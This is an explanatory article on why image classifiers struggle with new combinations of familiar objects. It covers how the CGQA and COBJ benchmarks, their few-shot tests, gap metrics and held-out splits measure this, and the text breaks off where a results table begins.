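# Why vision models fail to recognise new combinations of familiar objects, and how modular designs are tested against this

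## What it means to recognise a new combination of familiar objects

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle an input correctly when every part of it is familiar but the parts have not occurred together before. In image recognition the parts are usually objects, and the plainest test goes like this. Someone trains a classifier on pictures that each contain either a door and a shirt or grass and a table. The classifier then receives a picture of grass and a shirt. It has met grass and it has met shirts, but never in one image. Liao, Wei and colleagues (2023) used this example, in *Does Continual Learning Meet Compositionality?*, to introduce CGQA, a benchmark that places cropped photographs of objects in a grid. (The example is a simplification. In the benchmark's own list, door with shirt is one of the pairs that training leaves out.)

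The problem matters because nobody can photograph every combination. Twenty-one kinds of object make 210 pairs and 1,330 triples. Larger datasets alone do not fill the gaps. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that plausible descriptions such as "melted apple" hardly ever occur in LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images.

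In this field, a concept is a part that can combine with others, such as an object (a shirt) or an attribute (green). A combination is the set of concepts present in one image. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) informally defines compositional generalisation as predicting unknown combinations of known concepts. For example, a model that has learned from yellow apples and green bananas should recognise a green apple. The paper's formal definition requires that no combination that can occur in training can also occur in testing, and that the process turning concepts into images and labels stays the same.

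Disjoint sets alone let in too much, since a test made of bikes and mirrors would share no combination with {door, shirt} either. A usable definition needs two conditions:

1. No combination occurs in both sets: $S_{\text{train}} \cap S_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$.
2. Every concept that occurs in $S_{\text{test}}$ also occurs somewhere in $S_{\text{train}}$.

Liao and colleagues call these novelty and solvability. They take solvability to mean that the learner should see each concept combined with a variety of others, so that it has a fair chance of working out what the concept is.

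The second condition separates the problem from recognising unseen objects, which is much harder. Camposampiero and colleagues call a test with unseen attribute values extrapolation, and none of the more than 5,000 models they trained managed it properly. A change of image style is also a different problem. If a classifier trained on photographs of a door and a shirt together fails on a pencil drawing of them, only the style is new. A test can combine a new style with a new combination of objects, so careful testers check for both. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested models on synthetic scenes whose objects combine familiar properties in new ways, then repeated one test with unfamiliar backgrounds as well. The results hardly changed, so the backgrounds were probably not what made the test hard.

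The usual measure of failure on new combinations is the compositional gap, which is accuracy on seen combinations minus accuracy on unseen combinations of the same concepts. Because both sets use the same concepts, poor recognition of one concept, such as shirts, does not by itself produce a large gap.

### Objects, attributes and single-object training

More than one problem goes by this name. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, note that the related term "combinatorial generalisation" has no agreed definition and that some authors use the two terms interchangeably. They distinguish changing which objects a scene contains from changing which features occur together on a fixed set of objects. Vision researchers also study a version in which the training pictures contain no combinations.

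Objects can be combined with other objects, such as grass with a shirt. Any object may appear with any other, each keeps roughly its own look and its own patch of the image, and the number of objects may grow. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, trace compositional learning to a principle from linguistics, that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. They distinguish systematicity (known parts in new combinations) from productivity (more parts than in training). For a model trained on {door, shirt} and {grass, table}, {grass, shirt} tests systematicity and {door, leaves, shirt, table} tests productivity.

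Combining an attribute with an object is a slightly different problem from combining several objects. A label takes one entry from a list of attributes and one from a list of objects, so the possible labels form a grid. With four colours, four shapes and two training combinations for each, the set-up of Uselis and colleagues covers eight cells of the grid in training and leaves the other eight for testing. But an attribute and its object occupy the same pixels. Nobody can crop the "wilted" out of a wilted sunflower (an example from Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026, in *WARM-CAT*), and wilting changes how the sunflower looks. A method that cuts the image into regions has an obvious way to handle grass with a shirt, but no obvious way to handle a wilted sunflower. Success on one problem is therefore weak evidence of success on the other. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at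 Compositional Generalisation* (2024) noted that work on models which split a scene into objects had dealt with new configurations of known objects and left new combinations of object properties relatively unexplored.

Training on single objects and then testing on several together removes co-occurrence from the labelled data. *One2multi Learning* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines this task with only a few training images per category, each showing one target object and labelled only with its category name. The test scenes may contain several objects from the same categories. In the set notation above, $S_{\text{train}}$ holds only {door}, {grass}, {shirt} and {table}, and every pair is new. The paper's reference method uses an encoder trained on unlabelled images, averages its features over the example pictures of each category, and labels a scene with the categories whose averages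 are closest. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true label sets as a share of their union. With ten images per category, the best encoders reached 66.5% on VOC and 38.7% on COCO, two standard collections of everyday photographs. These scores reflect a change in style as well as new combinations, because the training pictures came from a text-to-image model and the test scenes are real photographs.

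### Six pairs from four objects

Door, grass, shirt and table make six pairs. Suppose training covers four of them.

| Pair | Used for | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| door, shirt | training | 0 |
| shirt, table | training | 1 |
| grass, table | training | 2 |
| door, grass | training | 3 |
| grass, shirt | testing only | none |
| door, table | testing only | none |

Both conditions hold, and each object occurs in two training pairs. An ordinary classifier has a backbone, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into one score per label. For a picture of grass and a shirt, the head produces four scores, all for wrong labels. Each of these labels shares exactly one object with the picture, so none is closer to correct than the others. Accuracy on the unseen pairs is therefore zero whatever the backbone has learned, which makes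 it useless as a measurement.

The 0 and 1 in the label column also don't indicate that both pairs include a shirt. The same is true in CGQA, where Liao and colleagues give each pair one label and don't label the objects. {door, shirt} and {grass, shirt} therefore count as two unrelated classes, and the learner has to discover for itself that both contain a shirt.

### Giving the model a way to answer

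A tester therefore has to give the model some way to name the unseen pair. Three methods are common: fitting a new classifier from a few examples, asking the model to identify each object separately, and describing the label in words. Each requires something different of the model, and scores from one cannot be converted into scores from another.

Liao and colleagues freeze the backbone and replace the old head with a new classifier. They fit it on ten labelled pictures of each of ten new pairs, which it must tell apart. This choice comes from continual learning, where a network trains on a sequence of tasks without full access to the earlier data. The old head of such a network tends to favour the classes of the latest task, so they can test the features alone by replacing it.

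This requires features that represent both objects clearly enough for ten examples to suffice. The model doesn't have to recognise the pair unaided, because the new head learns from ten pictures of grass with a shirt before it is scored. Decent general-purpose features will therefore have some success without any compositional skill. To control for this, the protocol includes pairs of objects that never occurred in training. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026), which uses the same protocol, describes the control as a measure of how well features transfer, independent of composition. On CGQA, a network that simply trained on one task after another scored about 65% on unseen pairs of familiar objects and about 40% on pairs of unfamiliar ones, where guessing gives 10%. A good part of the 65% may therefore have little to do with having learned the familiar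 objects.

Instead of being asked which pair of objects is in an image, a model can be asked four yes-or-no questions, one each for door, grass, shirt and table. An unseen pair then needs no new output, because the model can answer yes to both of its objects. Uselis and colleagues do the equivalent for attributes, with separate heads for, say, colour and shape on a shared backbone. This approach requires labels for every concept during training, which CGQA does not provide.

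To recognise a new combination, a model needs each of its detectors to work whatever other objects are in the picture. Correct answers in training do not guarantee this. In the table, every training picture contains either grass or a shirt, never both, so a "grass" detector that has learned to detect the absence of a shirt makes no mistakes in training but fails on {grass, shirt}. Exact match, the score that Camposampiero and colleagues use, counts a whole picture as wrong if any one answer is wrong. Under this score, four independent detectors that are each right 90% of the time get only about two-thirds of pictures right.

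Describing the label in words requires a vision-language model, a network that encodes images and sentences so that matching ones are close together. Most of this work builds on CLIP. The tester writes a sentence for every candidate label, and the model picks the sentence nearest the image. Yan and colleagues start from the template "a photo of [attribute] [object]" and tune its wording, so an unseen pair can be labelled by filling in its attribute and object.

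A vision-language model has to handle new combinations in text as much as in images, because it must correctly represent a sentence about a wilted sunflower without having trained on that label. When an image contains two objects, the model must also keep track of which attribute belongs to which object. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) tests this with labels such as "green cylinder", "green cone" and "purple cylinder" for a picture of a green cylinder and a purple cone. A model that registers only green, purple, cone and cylinder cannot tell which of these labels is correct.

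With this method, the difficulty of the test depends heavily on the list of candidates. If the list contains only the two unseen pairs in the table, a model can choose correctly by recognising grass alone, because {grass, shirt} and {door, table} share no objects. *Prompt Tuning for Zero-shot Compositional Learning* (2023) treats a list of only unseen pairs as the easier setting and adds the seen pairs to make a harder one, since models tend to favour labels they trained on. *FlowComposer* (2026) gives the two standard protocols for attributes and objects. In the closed-world protocol, the candidates are the seen pairs plus the unseen pairs that occur in the test data. In the open-world protocol, they are all possible pairings of attributes and objects. Closed-world and open-world scores are not comparable, even on the same images.

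Whichever list is used, a vision-language model may already have seen a pair that the benchmark treats as new. These models have usually learned from a huge number of web images, which probably include a shirt lying on grass. Liao and colleagues call comparisons with pretrained models somewhat unfair for this reason.

### Modular designs

The ordinary classifier described above is monolithic: it uses one set of weights for all inputs and outputs. A modular design divides the network into modules, sub-networks that are each meant to handle one part of the problem. Modules for particular objects, attributes or inputs are also called "experts" or "specialists". *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes two more components. A routing function, or router, selects which modules process an input or sets how much each one counts, and an aggregation function merges their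 outputs. The designer can fix the routing by hand, if it is clear in advance which module should do what, or let the network learn it.

Some designs instead divide the image among slots. A slot is a vector that an attention mechanism ties to one region, ideally one object. Kapl and colleagues, for instance, compare a representation of seven slots with one of 256 vectors, each for a small patch of the image.

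A module that recognises only shirts should work equally well whether the shirt hangs by a door or lies on grass, so a modular model should not need training on each pairing of shirt and background. Quarantiello, Cossu and Lomonaco (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Experts Composition for Continual Learning*, even call such models invariant by design to changes of background or of the relations among objects. But separate weights do not guarantee that modules specialise, and a module nominally for shirts may have learned shirts near doors. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, cite earlier work in which modules did not match the parts of a task even when the task had clear parts, and in which a few modules did most of the computation. Test results so far are mixed. Willems and colleagues' own modular network beat the alternatives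 by 5.1 percentage points in the hardest setting of a test with held-out object pairings. The two modular methods that Liao and colleagues tried did worse on CGQA's unseen pairs than plain training on one task after another, but one of them beat every other continual-learning method on the unseen combinations in COBJ, the companion benchmark of natural photographs.

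## Building and scoring the test: CGQA and COBJ

Liao and colleagues assembled the CGQA images themselves, so they could choose every combination of objects. For COBJ, they searched ordinary photographs and had to use the combinations they found.

### Making a CGQA image

CGQA uses photographs from GQA, a dataset for visual question answering. GQA's annotations put a box around each object and name it, and many also record an attribute such as colour. Liao and colleagues built the benchmark from this data in five steps.

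1. They chose 21 kinds of object with many examples and many recorded attributes, among them plates, shirts, doors, grass, tables and helmets. They kept only objects more than 30 pixels wide and high.
2. For each kind they reserved one attribute for a later test. Green shirts, brown grass and white helmets, for instance, never appear in training.
3. They divided the remaining objects into four pools, for training, validation, ordinary testing and few-shot testing, so that no individual shirt turns up in two of them.
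4. To make an image, they cut two objects out of their photographs, resized each crop to 98 × 98 pixels and placed the two in randomly chosen cells of a 2 × 2 grid. The other two cells stay black, and the whole image measures 196 × 196 pixels.
5. They gave the image a single label, which stands for the pair.

The supplement by Liao and colleagues lists 100 of the 210 possible pairs for training, each with 1,000 training, 50 validation and 100 test images. It lists another 100 pairs as the new combinations. The remaining ten, such as bench with flower, appear in neither list.

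Liao and colleagues tried to use every object about equally often, but the training pairs are still uneven. Benches and leaves each occur in 13 of them, and tables in only four. Each object has only twenty possible partners, so objects that are rare in the training pairs are common in the new ones. Tables occur in 15 new pairs, and benches and leaves in six each. This imbalance matters for the scores, as explained below.

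The grid also leaves out much of what makes real scenes difficult. In a photograph of a room, a jacket may hide part of a shirt, and a plate looks small next to its table. In CGQA, objects never overlap, a building appears as large as a shoe, and the borders between objects always run along the same two lines, so a network does not need to work out where one object ends and the next begins. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* notes that this clear layout makes it easy to match slots with objects. The layout may therefore partly explain why a slot-based method does well here.

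The images also lack natural context. Grass and a table appear together because they were drawn at random, so knowing which objects usually occur together doesn't help. The exception is within a cell, where a crop includes whatever else was inside its box, so a hat may appear with a head. The lack of context is partly an advantage for a test of composition, since only the list of trained pairs links objects in different cells. But a high score on such images is weak evidence of how well a model would do on cluttered photographs.

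### COBJ and its photographs

COBJ takes its images from Objects365, a set of high-resolution photographs for object detection. Shrinking a whole photograph to the size a network accepts would leave many objects too small to recognise, so Liao and colleagues cropped the photographs first. For a combination such as car, person and street light, they picked the bounding boxes, one of each kind, whose centres were closest together and cut out the region around them. The objects keep their natural sizes, overlaps and surroundings.

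The benchmark uses 20 kinds of object. Training covers 30 combinations of two or three objects, with about 1,000 images for each, and testing uses 30 other combinations. Each combination is again a single class.

COBJ uses real photographs, so its training combinations are unbalanced. A person appears in 26 of the 30 combinations, while eight of the 20 objects, including the guitar, the desk and the lamp, occur in only one combination each. The guitar always appears with a microphone and a person, so the labels don't separate guitars from the look of a stage. For these eight objects, COBJ does not meet Liao and colleagues' own solvability condition. Some labels also include every object in another label. For example, "person, sneakers" and "person, sneakers, bracelet" are different classes, so the network has to detect that the bracelet is missing.

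A failure on COBJ is therefore harder to interpret than a failure on CGQA. The network may be unable to combine the concepts it has learned, or its training may not have been adequate for it to learn a concept such as "guitar" in the first place.

### A different dataset with nearly the same name

C-GQA, with a hyphen, is another benchmark made from GQA. *Learning Graph Embeddings for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2021) introduced it for combinations of an attribute and an object. Each image is a crop of one object, labelled with an attribute and the object's name. The first version had 457 attributes, 870 objects and over 9,300 combinations. Later work uses smaller counts. *Graph-guided Cross-composition Feature Disentanglement for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2024) lists 413 attributes, 674 objects and 39,298 images, with 5,592 seen and 2,175 unseen combinations.

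The labels distinguish C-GQA from CGQA more reliably than the hyphen does, because the supplement of the 2021 paper drops the hyphen in one place. If a "CGQA" result concerns hundreds of attributes, it belongs to C-GQA and doesn't show whether a network can handle two objects in one image.

### Training, freezing and testing again

The protocol begins with continual learning. CGQA's 100 trained pairs are split into ten tasks of ten pairs each, and the network trains on them in order. In the class-incremental version, one head covers the pairs from all tasks. In the task-incremental version, each task has its own head, and the network receives the task number with each image, so it only has to choose among ten pairs.

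The few-shot tests described earlier follow the last task and use a frozen backbone and a new head. Each test consists of 300 few-shot tasks, each with a new random draw of ten pairs, and its score is the average accuracy across them.

The code and data repository, *Compositional Few-Shot Testing (CFST)*, uses images of 128 × 128 pixels. Each pair contributes ten images for fitting the head, five for validation and ten for scoring, which makes 30,000 scored answers per test. The example code fits the head for 20 passes over the data with all 100 images in one batch, so a head with random starting weights gets only 20 small updates. A score therefore depends partly on how quickly a simple classifier can learn to use the features.

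The published confidence intervals, roughly ±0.7 points, measure the spread across the 300 few-shot tasks. They don't include variation from retraining the same network from a different starting point, so two methods can look clearly different even though a second training run might reverse their order.

Freezing part of the network also matters. When Liao and colleagues let the whole network adapt to the few examples, accuracy generally fell, because a large network overfits 100 images. One method that replays stored images dropped below 20%, although it had the best ordinary accuracy of the five non-modular methods in that comparison.

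Some papers report CGQA scores without following this protocol. Quarantiello and colleagues, for example, scored their composed experts on the ordinary test images of the 100 trained pairs, so their score doesn't measure recognition of new combinations.

### The five tests

The few-shot stage runs five times, each time on a different kind of image. The short names are those of the benchmark.

| Test | What is new to the network | Example |
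|---|---|---|
| Seen pairs (non) | only the individual crops | grass, table |
| New pairs (sys) | the pairing | grass, shirt |
| More objects (pro) | the combination and the number of objects | bench, pants, shoe |
| Changed attributes (sub) | the pairing and one attribute of each object | brown grass, green shirt |
| Unseen objects (noc) | the objects themselves | elephant, laptop |

The seen pairs are the baseline for the other tests. Their images use crops from the few-shot pool, so the network has trained on each pair but not on these particular objects. Tests on seen and new pairs therefore differ only in whether the pairing is new.

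"Pro", short for productivity, uses three or four objects per image. The full combination is new, but some pairs within it may have appeared in training. In the example, training included bench with pants and pants with shoe, but not bench with shoe. The images also look different from the training images, which always have exactly two black cells. Images with three objects have one black cell, and images with four have none.

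"Sub" stands for substitutivity. It uses the same 100 pairs as the test of new pairs (sys), but its images come from the pool with the reserved attributes, where plates are blue, doors are glass and poles are wooden. It checks whether a network that has learned red shirts and green grass can recognise a green shirt. Subtracting the sub score from the sys score isolates the effect of the attribute. COBJ has no such test, because Objects365 doesn't record attributes.

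"Noc", for non-compositional, uses 100 random pairs from 200 objects outside the training set. Liao and colleagues meant its score to be a lower limit. But the objects are not strictly unseen, even for a network trained only on the training set. They include jeans, sneakers, coats and vans, which look much like the training set's pants, shoes, jackets and cars. They also include wheels and windshields, which must often have appeared in the crops of cars.

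The tests also differ in how often a network must recognise both objects to answer correctly, which the averages don't show. In the test of new pairs, ten random pairs draw on only 21 objects and often overlap. By a rough calculation from the published lists, at least one object of the correct pair appears in none of the other nine pairs about two-thirds of the time, and recognising that object is then enough. In the test of unseen objects (noc), the pairs draw on 200 objects and rarely overlap, so one object is enough nearly every time. The noc questions are therefore easier in form, even if the objects are harder. Seen and new pairs overlap to about the same degree, so the comparison between those two is fair in this respect.

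### Harmonic means and gaps

Liao and colleagues summarise the five accuracies with harmonic means, which sit close to the lowest value and so penalise a network that does badly on any one test:

$$H_n = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{A_{\text{sys}}}+\frac{1}{A_{\text{pro}}}+\frac{1}{A_{\text{sub}}}}, \qquad H_r = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{A_{\text{non}}}+\frac{1}{A_{\text{noc}}}}$$

$H_n$ covers the three tests with new combinations of familiar objects, and $H_r$ covers the two reference tests. A third mean, $H_a$, applies the same formula to all five tests. On COBJ, $H_n$ has two terms and $H_a$ has four.

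For example, the network that trained on all CGQA pairs at once scored 88.14 on new pairs, 85.94 on images with more objects, 69.67 on changed attributes, 91.55 on seen pairs and 40.04 on unseen objects. The ordinary average of the five is 75.07, but $H_a$ is 68.28 because the low score on unseen objects pulls it down. $H_a$ is therefore a poor measure of compositional skill, since a network can raise it simply by getting better at unseen objects.

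The ratio of the two means, $H_n/H_r$, is not reliable either. *Plug-and-Play Compositionality for Boosting Continual Learning with Foundation Models* (Liao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports it as a sign of compositional generalisation, but it also rises when accuracy on unseen objects falls. For one of the paper's methods, the ratio rose from 1.09 to 1.15 while $H_n$ hardly changed and the noc score dropped from 76 to 69.

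For the question of new combinations, the two scores that matter most are those on seen and new pairs. Their difference, $A_{\text{non}} - A_{\text{sys}}$, is the compositional gap in percentage points. Liao and colleagues use a relative score instead:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{sys}} - A_{\text{non}}}{A_{\text{non}}}$$

It expresses the loss as a share of the accuracy on seen pairs, and it is negative when new pairs are harder.

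### What the 2023 networks scored

The main experiments of 2023 used ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. Joint training uses all 100 pairs at once and represents the best result one could hope for without a sequence of tasks. Plain finetuning trains on one task after another and does nothing to prevent forgetting. The other four methods try to limit it. ER stores old images and mixes them into later training, LwF penalises changes in the old classifiers' outputs, GEM alters weight updates that would harm earlier tasks, and EWC protects the weights that mattered most for those tasks. The table gives the class-incremental results on CGQA in percent, with gaps and relative scores calculated from the published accuracies.

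| Method | Seen pairs | New pairs | Gap (points) | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 91.55 | 88.14 | 3.41 | −3.7% |
| Plain finetuning | 68.54 | 64.73 | 3.81 | −5.6% |
| ER | 77.27 | 71.38 | 5.89 | −7.6% |
| LwF | 76.56 | 71.22 | 5.34 | −7.0% |
| GEM | 72.65 | 66.56 | 6.09 | −8.4% |
| EWC | 69.03 | 64.99 | 4.04 | −5.9% |

The first two rows show that plain finetuning lost about 23 points on both seen and new pairs. The gap between seen and new pairs is 3.41 points in one row and 3.81 in the other, a difference well inside the margin of error. Finetuning made the network worse overall, but there is little sign that it caused a special weakness on new combinations.

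Ranking methods by gap alone can also mislead. Replay improved on plain finetuning by 8.7 points on seen pairs and 6.7 on new ones, so its gap was wider. A ranking by gap would therefore place plain finetuning above replay, even though plain finetuning gets fewer new pairs right. A network that has learned almost nothing has almost no gap. With a vision transformer as the backbone, the task-incremental version of GEM scored 15.31 on seen pairs and 14.09 on new ones, where guessing gives 10. Its gap of 1.2 points is the smallest in that set of results.

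So the accuracy on new pairs and the gap have to appear together. The relative score helps a little, since it gives that failed GEM network −8.0%, but it can't replace the accuracy either.

The gap may also reflect how often each object appears, not only the difficulty of composition. Both lists use the same 21 objects, but in different proportions. Suppose a network recognises tables poorly because they appeared in only four training pairs, and its accuracy is 20 points lower on any pair with a table. Tables occur in 4% of the seen pairs and 15% of the new ones, so they alone would open a gap of about 2.2 points. That would be a large part of the 3.41-point gap under joint training, and it would have nothing to do with combining objects. The published averages don't show how much of the gap arises this way, but accuracies for each object would.

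The protocol probably also contributes to the small gaps on CGQA, since the new head learns from ten images of each new pair before it is scored.

The gap is far larger on COBJ, at 37.6 points. With ten classes per task, joint training scored 84.99 on seen combinations and 47.42 on new ones. The natural explanation is that in real photographs a network can learn the typical look of a combination, such as a stage or a street, which doesn't carry over to new combinations.

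These COBJ figures can't be compared directly with those in the main paper, which come from a version with three classes per task, where guessing gives 33%. In that version, the same comparison is 83.38% against 72.70%, a gap of 10.7 points. The seen score here is also oddly high. On the ordinary test images, where the jointly trained network had to choose among all 30 combinations, it was right only 37.47% of the time. It is hard to see how choosing among ten instead, with a fresh head, could account for the whole jump to 85%, so the 37.6-point gap is somewhat suspect until someone explains it.

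(The two modular methods mentioned earlier, RPSnet and MNTDP, appear in the same tables.)

### How much of the failure is forgetting

In continual learning, a network may fail to recognise grass with a shirt because it can't combine the two or because it has forgotten how to recognise grass. Most results on these benchmarks don't separate these causes.

Some of the forgetting happens in the head, and the protocol excludes that part by replacing the head. After plain finetuning, the network with its original head classified 8.38% of the ordinary test images correctly across all 100 pairs. A network that knew only the last ten pairs could score at most 10%, so this one had evidently forgotten all but the end of the sequence. Yet with a new head, the same features reached 64.73% on new pairs. LwF is an even clearer case, scoring 9.11% with its old head but nearly the best of the continual learners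 on new pairs with a new head.

Forgetting also affects the features. To measure this, Liao and colleagues split the 21 objects into 14 "fresh" ones that occur in the last training task and seven "old" ones that don't: bench, chair, grass, jacket, plate, shoe and table. They ran separate few-shot tests for each group, with two candidate pairs per test. The continual learners did better on the fresh objects, for both seen and new pairs. The relative loss on new pairs was also smaller for fresh objects than for old ones, so forgetting hurts new combinations more than familiar ones. The jointly trained network, which shouldn't be subject to forgetting, had the smallest loss on both groups.

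Most of the old objects had been seen recently. Six of the seven had appeared in the eighth or ninth of the ten tasks, and only the jacket had been absent since the sixth. The test also has few pairs, ten seen and eleven new. Pairs drawn from seven objects overlap more than pairs drawn from fourteen, so the questions about old objects are harder to begin with. But the joint network held up better on the same questions, so forgetting probably explains most of the difference.

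It is useful to train a second copy of any network on all the data at once. Without that joint result, someone could easily attribute all the lost accuracy to a lack of compositional ability. In the table above, the sequence of tasks accounts for about 23 points of lost accuracy on new pairs and almost none of the gap.

How the sequence is divided into tasks also affects scores. When Liao and colleagues split the same 30 COBJ combinations into three, five or ten tasks, nearly every method did worse on new combinations as the tasks became smaller. They explain that a task with few classes requires few distinctions, so the features learned from it may not be enough for later combinations. For example, shape is enough to tell a horse from a person, but the network must also use texture to tell a horse from a zebra. The CGQA results for joint training fit this explanation. Joint training scored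 88.14 on new pairs with one head for all 100 pairs, but only 82.16 with separate heads of ten pairs each.

### More images of the same pairs

Liao and colleagues also varied the number of CGQA training images per pair. Accuracy on both seen and new pairs rose with more images. The relative score improved at first, then levelled off at about 300 images per pair, and they concluded that a learner needs about that many to acquire compositional ability on this benchmark.

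An object occurs in nine or ten trained pairs on average, so 300 images per pair means nearly 3,000 crops of each object. A dataset with fewer pairs per object would level off at a different number of images per pair. The gap also remains after levelling off, because beyond 300 images accuracy on new pairs stays at a constant fraction of accuracy on seen ones. More images of the same 100 pairs improve the network overall but don't further reduce the relative disadvantage of the other 110.

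### The order of the tests changes with the network

With ResNet-18, the five tests usually fell in the same order of difficulty. Seen pairs were easiest, followed by images with three or four objects, new pairs, changed attributes and unseen objects. Liao and colleagues suggest that images with more objects were easier than new pairs because the additional objects help the network to understand the image. Each additional object is also a further clue to the right answer.

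That depends on the material. In a companion benchmark called CPIN, the same researchers filled a 3 × 3 grid with parts of objects, such as a bird's head or a car's tyre. Images with more parts were harder there than ordinary new combinations. LwF, for instance, scored 64.45 on the ordinary combinations but 57.87 on images with more parts. It scored only 17.97 on unseen parts, so the lower limit is much closer to guessing when the images are built from parts instead of whole objects.

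When Liao and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, part of the order of scores reversed. Plain finetuning scored 50.49 on new pairs, 55.14 with more objects and 60.91 with changed attributes. The changed-attribute test, with its green shirts and brown grass, became the easiest of the five. They attribute this to the known tendency of convolutional networks to rely more on texture and transformers more on shape. Most of the reserved attributes are colours or materials, which do not change an object's shape.

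This may be part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, because a network that ignored colour would do equally well on new pairs with and without the change. The network tested here did ten points better with the change, and even beat its own score on seen pairs, 54.26. A likely reason is that every shirt in the test is green and every plate is blue, in both the ten examples and the scored images, so the new head can identify the object by its colour without learning to recognise a shirt. If so, a high score on the sub test can reflect this shortcut as well as the skill the test is meant to measure. The reversal isn't universal. The jointly trained transformer with a single head still scored lower on changed attributes (80.53) than on new pairs (83.68).

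### When the backbone has seen the "unseen" objects

In 2023 Liao and colleagues could treat the noc test as a lower limit because a network trained only on CGQA had never been trained on images of elephants. This reasoning fails for most current methods, which start from a backbone already trained on millions of images.

The clearest evidence comes from a network with no CGQA training. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* includes results for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images. Its weights were frozen, and a simple comparison with the average of the examples replaced a trained head. It scored 60.82 on new pairs, 61.88 on seen pairs and 83.28 on unseen objects. The unseen-object score, supposedly the lower limit, is more than 20 points above the other two. The paper's explanation is that the objects are unseen only with respect to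 CGQA, and DINOv2 had already learned about them. The form of the questions probably contributes too, because the competing answers rarely include either object from a pair like elephant and laptop.

This happens with more than one backbone. Liao, Han and colleagues (2026) used a transformer pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K dataset, and five of the eight methods, before anything was added to them, scored higher on unseen objects than on seen pairs.

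The distinction between seen and new pairs also loses its meaning for frozen DINOv2, which was not trained on either list in the benchmark. Its scores on the two lists are equal within the margin of error, which is reassuring because it means the lists are about equally hard for a network that learned from neither. But DINOv2, like the vision-language models discussed earlier, may have encountered some of the new pairs in pretraining, and no one can confidently check its 142 million training images for all 100 of them.

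A tester who uses a pretrained backbone can at least measure what it could already do by running all five tests on the frozen backbone before any training on the benchmark. If a method built on DINOv2 then scores 90 on new pairs, the relevant comparison is with the 61 that frozen DINOv2 scored, rather than with the 10 expected from guessing or with the noc score. Both runs have to use the same classifier, because changing the classifier alone can raise the scores. On the same frozen DINOv2 features, another simple way of matching images to examples raised the score on new pairs from 60.82 to 66.50, and the score on images with more objects from 65.12 to 83.11.

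## Choosing which combinations to hold out

CGQA comes with a fixed list of unseen pairs, but researchers who build their own test must choose which combinations to leave out of training, and that choice can decide the result. Camposampiero and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on dSprites, a set of small black-and-white images in which a simple shape varies in size and position. The trained network recognised every image of one held-out combination, but only 21% of the images in their main test. In both tests, every concept appeared in training and no test combination did, as a fair test requires.

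The single held-out combination was easy because nearly identical ones, such as the same shape at the same size slightly further left, remained in the training set. The main test left out whole blocks of combinations.

### Counting shared attributes

The two conditions don't limit how closely a test combination may resemble a training one. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore add a number, the compositional similarity index $c$. Suppose every image has $I$ attributes, such as shape, size and colour. For a test combination $y$,

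$$\kappa(y) = \max_{x \in S_{\text{train}}} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \mathbf{1}[x_i = y_i]$$

counts how many values $y$ shares with the most similar training combination. It can't exceed $I-1$, because a combination that shared all $I$ values would itself be in the training set. The index $c$ is the lowest $\kappa$ that the split allows, so it describes the hardest test items.

The test gets easier as $c$ increases. At $c = 0$, some test images share no shape, size or colour with any training image. At $c = I$, the test is an ordinary one, with new images of combinations seen in training. Compositional generalisation covers the values in between. Earlier studies used that name for results at both ends of this range, some with $\kappa = 1$ and others with $\kappa = I - 1$.

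### Splitting 64 combinations

Camposampiero and colleagues build a split for any $c$ with a procedure they call orthotopic evaluation, after the box-shaped regions it removes. For example, three attributes with four values each, numbered 0 to 3, make 64 combinations. Values 2 and 3 are the upper half of each attribute.

1. List every group of $c + 1$ attributes.
2. For each group, remove from training all combinations in which every attribute of the group lies in its upper half.
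3. Use the removed combinations as the test set.

For $c = 2$, the only group contains all three attributes. The procedure removes the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations in which every value is 2 or 3. The held-out combination (2, 2, 2) then shares two values with (0, 2, 2), which stays in training.

For $c = 1$ there are three groups of two attributes. Each group removes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, and the 8 corner combinations belong to all three groups, so the total is 3 × 16 − 2 × 8 = 32. Training contains no combination with two or more upper values. The nearest training combinations to (2, 2, 2), such as (2, 0, 0), share only one value with it.

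Only the eight corner combinations are that far from training. The other 24, such as (2, 2, 0), share two values with a training combination. In larger datasets, the hardest combinations are even rarer. Shapes3D has five attributes, and by a rough calculation from the published thresholds, fewer than one in a hundred test combinations in its $c = 1$ split share only one value with the closest training combination, while about two-thirds share four.

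At $c = 1$, training includes every individual value, but each test item contains at least one pair of values that never occurred together in training. At $c = 2$, training includes every pair of values, and only some triples are missing. A network that has learned "small cube" as a single unit, rather than as small plus cube, can therefore pass at $c = 2$. At $c = 1$, the test items contain pairs for which it has learned no such unit.

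Holding out eight of the 64 combinations also removes much less training data than holding out 32. To keep this difference from skewing the comparison, Camposampiero and colleagues moved the thresholds so that each split left out about 40% of the data. In the example, counting three of the four values as upper for every attribute gives a $c = 2$ test of 27 combinations. Counting two values as upper for two of the attributes and one value for the third gives a $c = 1$ test of 24.

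### More than 5,000 training runs

The study covers six datasets with labels for every attribute. Five are synthetic, and the sixth, MPI3D, consists of photographs of small objects on a robot arm. The networks range from simple multilayer perceptrons to convolutional networks and transformers. Each network predicted three to six attributes, and only exact matches counted as correct.

The table gives ResNet-18's results in percent. The second column shows accuracy on new images of seen combinations, measured in the $c = 1$ split.

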